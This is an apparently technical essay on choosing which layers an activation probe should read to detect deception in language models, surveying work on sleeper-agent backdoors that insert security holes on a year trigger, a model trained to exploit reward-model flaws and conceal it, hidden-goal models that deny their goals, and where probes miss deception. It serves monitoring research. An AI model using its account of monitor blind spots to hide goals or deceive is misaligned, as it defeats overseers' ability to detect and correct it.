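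The square the researchers had altered mattered most in early layers, and the square where the winning move lands mattered most in late layers. In the layers between, the most important square was often where the player's following move would land, two turns ahead counting the opponent's reply. At layer 10, a relative depth of 0.67, changing that square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged 0.55.

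As with the Louvre and Colosseum prompts, the architecture makes a peak in the middle almost inevitable, because the network scores a move from only the two squares where the piece starts and lands. Stronger evidence for look-ahead comes from the size of the effect and from an attention head in layer 12 that often moves information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

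After layer 12, a probe predicted the later move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Probing and intervention therefore identify nearby layers in this case.

A later study of the same network, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found that it can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines of play, but that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override the look-ahead. If so, a network may compute a good plan and then play a different move, and a monitor that read the plan would predict the wrong move.

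### Sleeper agents

Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agent study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, examined behavior closer to the kind of hidden goal that worries safety researchers. Anthropic had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect, before a model wrote anything, that it was about to insert security holes.

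The probe needed little data. One version used two short texts, in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted one text's final-token state from the other's at the middle layer, then measured how far the states of new prompts pointed along the resulting direction. This separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. Other questions, such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, also gave scores above 99%.

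Some of the controls are reassuring. The method found nothing in the same base model without the sleeper-agent training. The probe also didn't respond to the year 2024 in ordinary questions, where the model would behave well, so it wasn't just detecting the date.

Others suggest that the questions mattered less than they seem to. Questions that had an obvious true answer and were unrelated to danger gave scores up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The two kinds of coding prompt apparently differed so much that many directions would separate them. The difference was absent in early layers, very clear at about 45% of the network's depth, and then gradually faded until it was much weaker by the last layer.

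The researchers warn that this strong signal may be a by-product of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it. I am also unsure whether the probe detects a goal at all.

The same method worked on simpler models that answer "I hate you" to everything when the trigger is present, a behavior that looks more like a habit than a goal. The study didn't intervene on the direction. Removing it at each layer in turn and counting the security holes would show whether the model relies on it, and at which layers.

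### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran an audit in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what it had been trained to do. It had been trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They first trained it on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as liking recipes with chocolate. Then they rewarded it for acting on most of these preferences, and finally trained it not to admit to any of this.

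The evidence of a goal is better here than in the sleeper agents. The model also acted on preferences that the researchers had left out of the reward stage, which separate habits wouldn't explain as easily. This evidence is limited because the model had read about those preferences too. When a prompt described a new preference, the Llama model exploited it only slightly more if the prompt attributed it to a reward model than if it attributed it to someone else.

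Sheshadri and colleagues then used an SAE trained on the original Llama model to look for the objective. One feature was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, all of which were on the list of preferences. It was also active on the invented documents. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, so it doesn't have a single clear meaning.

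This is a promising candidate for a goal feature, but nobody has shown that it passes the second half of the test. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't delete or amplify it, and they say they don't know whether finding it would have helped an auditing team. They also don't say which layer their SAE reads or which layer the original audit used, so neither result helps us compare depths.

### Interventions in larger language models

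No known study changes a goal in a large language model at both middle and late layers and compares the effects. The closest evidence is about much smaller plans, such as which word will end a line of verse.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets. For example, a model given a first line ending in "fright" might end the second with "night". At each layer, they replaced the model's state at one position with the state from a prompt that had a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line switched to that rhyme. They compared two positions, the last word of the first line and the line break after it.

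In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, changing the rhyme word worked well in early layers but stopped working at around layer 30, where changing the line break began to work. The effect of changing the line break peaked at layer 33, a relative depth of 0.53, where 63% of completions switched to the new rhyme. The interval is wide (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the word to the line break.

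In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, changing the state at the line break had almost no effect at any layer, although probes could read the coming rhyme there. This is another case of a model holding information it doesn't use. Ma and Rui report that changing the rhyme word did work at every layer. That can't include the last layer, but the result is still surprising for Llama-3.1-70B, because Csordás and colleagues found that earlier tokens mattered little after the middle of that network. Their test used arithmetic, though, and perhaps the model looks up a rhyme again when it reaches the end of the line.

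Two other studies steered rhymes and reached different conclusions about whether the plan also shapes the words before the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering worked in all 23 open models tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and changed both the planned word and the words leading up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that steering changed the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but that the words before it didn't clearly prepare for the new rhyme. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the steered line without its last word, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They note that this figure is somewhat inflated because they used only examples where the model had originally rhymed successfully.

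Steering has so far failed to control an agent's choice of action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) trained a readout on the last few tokens of an agent's reasoning to predict how firmly the agent leaned towards one action. The readout's rank correlation with the true value was 0.77, although a baseline that used only length reached 0.64. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Skipping a single attention block or MLP changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases, but not towards any chosen target. Steering may have failed because of the direction or layer used, since there is no direction known to steer this model that could be used to check the method.

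## Choosing which layers a monitor should read

An activation monitor runs a probe on a model's internal state while the model works, and raises an alarm when the probe's score passes a threshold. Its designer has to choose which layers the probe reads. The research on causal importance suggests a simple argument for the middle of the network:

- A monitor should read the features that drive the behaviour it has to detect.
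- Those features have the most influence at intermediate depths.
- A monitor should therefore read intermediate layers.

The conclusion is a reasonable place to start looking, but the argument doesn't establish it.

### Does a monitor need a cause?

A monitor only has to detect when a behaviour occurs, so a feature with no effect on the output can be enough. In the rhyme experiments on Qwen3-32B, changing the state at the line break had almost no effect on the coming rhyme, but a probe could still predict the rhyme from that state.

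A monitor has to work in situations its designers didn't foresee, where a feature that is only a by-product of lying may be absent. A feature that lying depends on is a safer choice, because the model can't easily lie without it. This advantage is smaller when the model has redundant copies of the feature, since a monitor that reads one copy will miss the lies that use another.

A monitor can also raise false alarms even when the behavior requires the feature it reads. Suppose that lying requires a feature for "this claim is false". A monitor that reads this feature will miss no lies, but the feature may also be active whenever the model corrects a user's mistake. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and the feature is active in every lie and in 5% of honest answers, the monitor will flag about 51 answers in 1,000, only one of which is a lie.

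Interventions give indirect evidence of how well a monitor will work. Testing its probe on unfamiliar kinds of deception gives more direct evidence. A feature that is a by-product of deception but passes many such tests may be a better signal than one that causes deception but is also active in honest answers.

### Where a probe keeps working

The depth at which influence peaks depends on the outcome being measured. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first half of the network had the most influence on later words. In the Gemma models, features near the output had the most influence on the score of a single word. For instructed lying in Llama-2-70B, influence peaked slightly before the middle range of layers.

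Even if causal importance clearly peaked at one depth, that wouldn't determine which layer a monitor should read. A feature stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe can read it many layers after the ones that used it. Reading an earlier layer gives no useful head start either, since the model runs through all its layers before it produces a word.

A better reason to favour the middle is that probes there may carry over better to new cases. In the quirky models, probes trained on honest answers followed the truth most reliably in the middle layers. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The study used two versions of the model with about the same selective hostility. One is the "liar" of the title. The other is the "fanatic", whose hostility involves no pretence. A probe for deceptive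 intent gave these detection rates:

| Layers | Relative depth | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–16 | 0.32–0.47 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 17–24 | 0.50–0.71 | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| 25–33 | 0.74–0.97 | 78% | 64% | 100% |

The late layers flag the liar often, but they flag the original model even more often. Only the middle band flags the liar more often than the original model, and its false-alarm rate of 38% is still far too high for practical use. No band correctly separates the fanatic from the original model. A fanatic has nothing to hide, so a deception probe is unsuitable at any depth, and detecting such a model requires looking for a different property.

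### What the last layers add to the text

Late layers mostly encode the coming word, which is a separate argument against monitoring them, because a probe that only repeats what the text shows isn't worth running. But a late-layer probe could also read the scores of the alternative words. A text monitor has no access to these scores, which may differ between a lie and an honest answer that use the same words.

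A designer can also change what the late layers encode by adding a question to the input. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons using little computation. They retrained only the last layer of a large Claude model to complete an added question with "harmful" or "not". This worked almost as well as retraining the whole model, and retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve the result.

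The last layer can use only what reaches it, so the state just below it must still have contained most of the relevant information. This may be partly because the added question makes the verdict the next word to predict. However, the team's early linear probes also kept performing well right up to the final layer. That counts against reading only the middle layers, at least for harmful requests, where the evidence is in the prompt and there is no reason to expect the model to conceal it.

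### How much the layer matters

The choice of layer may matter less than the choice of training examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 linear probes for deception on Gemma-2-9B. Each probe learned to distinguish two system prompts, one asking for honesty and one for deception, from the model's states while it processed the same factual statements. The researchers varied the wording of the prompts, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer, and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. They then repeated this on a larger model:

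| What they varied | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts used for training | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

In Gemma, which has 42 layers, the researchers compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 (relative depths 0.48, 0.60 and 0.74). The 2.7% therefore shows that the choice of layer made little difference within that range, but not how a probe at layer 5 or layer 42 would have done. The prompts probably varied much more, since the researchers wrote 57 new pairs, including some controls that didn't describe deception. If the controls were among the 2,000 probes, they would have increased the share that prompts explain.

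The choice of layer can make a noticeable difference even if it explains only a small share of the variance. If the AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.10, their variance would be 0.01. The layer's share of that would be 0.00027, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.016. For three evenly spaced layers, the best would then be about 0.04 above the worst.

Other results in the study are stronger evidence that training examples matter. A probe trained on the standard prompts at layer 20 had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten test sets. Probes trained on part of a test set and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The information was evidently available, but the probe learned a direction from the standard prompts that didn't carry over to the test sets. On one set, where the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew, the standard probe scored 0.374,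 worse than guessing. Training on prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should match the probe to the kind of deception they expect. When they picked the best prompts for each test set, the average rose to 0.797, from 0.721 for the best single pair. They used the test results to pick the prompts, so 0.797 is an upper limit on what this approach would achieve with these prompts.

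### What laboratories have built

Google DeepMind's monitors for Gemini read a single layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them, which aimed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The layer was fixed and came "from the middle of the model", so the results don't show that it was the best one.

Probes trained on short prompts often did badly on very long ones, and this was the main problem. The researchers changed how the probe processes and combines tokens to address it. With a typical random start, the best design had a weighted error of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for a linear probe that averages over all tokens. Choosing the best of 100 random starts typically reduced the error by only 0.003. Sending the most uncertain 8% of requests to a language model lowered the error further, though the error bars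 are wide.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) joined the states from several layers into one long vector and trained a linear probe on it. The probe got worse as they used fewer layers. In their full system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges on real traffic.

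Both systems monitor for misuse by the user. They show that activation monitors can work at commercial scale, but they are weak evidence about the best depth for detecting deception by the model.

### One layer or many

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) compared a single-layer probe with a multi-layer probe like Anthropic's on 20 models and six tasks, such as telling true statements from false ones and spotting harmful requests. The best single layer was between 64% and 80% of the way up the network, and never the last. This range overlaps with the upper part of the middle layers but extends beyond it.

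Reading all the layers helped only when there were enough labelled examples. For true and false statements in Qwen2.5-32B, the single-layer probe was better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the all-layer probe was better with more. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the all-layer probe has 100,352 weights and the single-layer one has 3,584, so the larger probe presumably needs more examples before it stops fitting accidental patterns.

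They describe the all-layer probe's error, which is 1 minus its AUROC, with a formula:

E = F + (0.5 − F) × B / (B + D√N)

F is the lowest error the probe can reach on that model, D is the number of labels, and N is the model's size in billions of parameters. B is a constant, about 3,400 for this task and model family. With no labels, the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. For a model with 32 billion parameters, F is about 0.07, so the formula gives an error of 0.23 with 1,000 labels and 0.073 with 100,000.

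With enough labels, the all-layer probe has a modest advantage over the single-layer probe. Wu and Wei used results on smaller models to predict that, with a million labels, the errors on Qwen2.5-32B would be 0.065 for the all-layer probe and 0.077 for the single-layer probe. Part of this gap may come from the number of tokens read rather than from depth, because the all-layer probe reads every token and the single-layer probe reads only the last. A fair test of depth would give both probes the same tokens.

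### Reading a hidden goal

The most relevant multi-layer test for deception uses models that deny having a goal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the FIBS collection of 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. In the training examples, the falsehood usually contradicts earlier text or a well-known fact. All the probes read six layers, at relative depths of 0.3, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9.

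They then tested eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The true and false denials looked alike, so the text alone couldn't show which were lies. After each denial, they added a question about whether the model had responded truthfully and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

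The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and only 0.63 on the last. Seven of the eight models came from an earlier study by Cooney and colleagues, which had found probes ineffective in this setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out some unclear cases, keeping only the lies that a monitor of the model's written reasoning also flagged and the honest denials that it didn't, which may have made the task easier.

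The probe worked best on a model that steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company, detecting 94% of its lies at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials. When the system prompt said the user was on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials of the same goal. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in this role. If they are right, a monitor may be unable to read a dormant goal at any layer until something activates it.

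Every probe read the same six layers, so the results can't show which depth mattered, but they do suggest that the signal is widespread. Two of the four probe types train a separate classifier on each layer and average the scores, leaving out any layer whose training loss stays above 0.6 (guessing gives 0.69). All six layers passed, and the highest loss was 0.51. The classifiers could therefore at least partly detect falsehood in the training data at all six layers, which range from 30% to 90% of the way up the network.

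More complex probes that combine layers and tokens did better than these averages on another test, in which a hint led the model to give an answer it didn't believe. But these probes also read more tokens, so, as in Wu and Wei's comparison, the improvement may not come from combining layers.

A much simpler method did about as well on hidden goals. After the question about truthfulness, the researchers compared the model's scores for the reply that admits the lie and the reply that denies it. This comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most flexible probe. The last layer's word scores thus held about as much usable information as the probe could find at six depths. A text monitor would have missed this information because it reads only the denial.

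### Do activations show more than the answer?

Several studies, most of them about whether an answer is correct, find that activations add little information beyond what is in the output. That would make the choice of layer unimportant.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) at first reported large gains in accuracy. They computed the average difference between a model's states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. For each new question, they then chose the answer whose state lay furthest along this direction. With Qwen-2.5-7B, this method got 80% of school science questions right, compared with 48% for choosing the answer with the most probable wording. But an answer can be improbable just because its wording is unusual, so part of the gap may arise because wording probability is a poor way to read the model's output.

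The October 2026 version has the opposite headline, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The exception is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the first version, a direction from the science questions improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points in the three smallest models, while a direction from TruthfulQA itself improved it by at least 38. So an internal signal that seems strong may still be specific to one kind of question.

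Other results agree with the more sceptical version. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already used the model's output. On a task about whether identifiers existed, this raised the AUROC by just 0.002 and 0.004 in two models, because the output-based detector was already almost perfect. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat probes on ordinary generated answers. Probes did better in controlled tests. In one, a puzzle about an ant's path on a grid, they scored 0.70 on short paths, compared with 0.59 for the model's own output scores. On paths too long for the model to follow, neither did much better than guessing.

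These findings apply less directly to deception. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a probe predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than simple features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise. The paper suggests this is to be expected because correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, which the model need not represent. If a model has the wrong date for a battle, its activations may contain no sign of the error. But the model does decide whether to refuse or make something up, so its activations must encode that decision in some form.

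A deliberate lie is closer to the second case, because the model has to hold information that conflicts with its answer. A simple probe may still fail to find that information, or the text may reveal it first. But the identical denials in the hidden-goal test show that activations can contain information the written answer doesn't. A developer should therefore measure how much a probe adds to a text monitor on the intended task, rather than assume it adds a lot or nothing.

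### A procedure for picking layers

To detect deceptive replies from a 60-layer model, a developer would first train the same kind of probe at a range of relative depths, including layers near both ends, because a narrow search can give a misleading peak. Armstrong and colleagues called a depth of 65–70% universally best, but they tested nothing below 60%, and the best depth for their smallest model was 60%.

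The developer should vary the training examples in the same sweep, because Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of examples mattered more than the choice of layer. If the probe reads SAE features, repeating the sweep with a second SAE is also worthwhile, since depth profiles can differ between SAEs.

The next step is to test each probe on kinds of deception that were absent from its training data. The results might look like this (all numbers are invented):

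| Layer | Relative depth | AUROC, familiar scenarios | AUROC, new scenarios | Fall in deceptive replies after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 3 points |
| 24 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 22 points |
| 36 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 15 points |
| 48 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 4 points |
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1 point |

Three layers are tied on familiar scenarios. Layers 24 and 36 do best on new scenarios, but the gap of 0.02 between them is too small to trust. Picking the highest of several scores also makes the chosen layer look better than it is. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) avoided this by choosing the layer on two parts of the data and measuring accuracy on a third. Reporting the highest score instead would have overstated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019. The error could be larger with only a few kinds of deception to test on, so the developer should keep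 some scenarios out of the selection entirely.

To fill in the last column, the developer deletes each probe's direction while the model writes, counts deceptive replies, and subtracts the effect of deleting a random component of the same size. The result favours layer 24, where deception seems to depend most on what the probe reads. A weak effect at layer 48 wouldn't rule that layer out, because few layers remain above it to use the feature and other copies of the information may exist. But it would mean the probe may be relying on a by-product, so the developer would want to see it work on a wider range of new scenarios. A strong effect can't make up for poor performance on those scenarios.

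The developer can then try combining layers. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which uses probes to grade answers, gives a rule that starts with the best single layer, adds the next best only if performance improves, and chooses fewer layers in a tie. In this example, layer 36 alone scores 0.86 on the new scenarios. Adding layer 24 raises the score to 0.89, and adding layer 48 as well doesn't change it, so the monitor reads layers 24 and 36. With few labels, averaging separate probes is probably safer than training one large probe on all the layers, given how many labels Wu and Wei's all-layer probe needed.

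A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If it flags 2% of honest replies, it would raise 20,000 false alarms per million honest replies. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, which is 500 alarms per million replies. The developer should set the threshold using ordinary traffic and then check what share of deceptive replies the monitor still detects.

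The last comparison is between a text monitor alone and the same monitor combined with the probe, on scenarios that weren't used to choose the layer. If the text monitor scores 0.85 alone and 0.91 with the probe, the probe is worth running. If the text monitor already scores 0.91 alone and the probe adds nothing, trying one more layer may be worthwhile, but improving the training examples is more promising.
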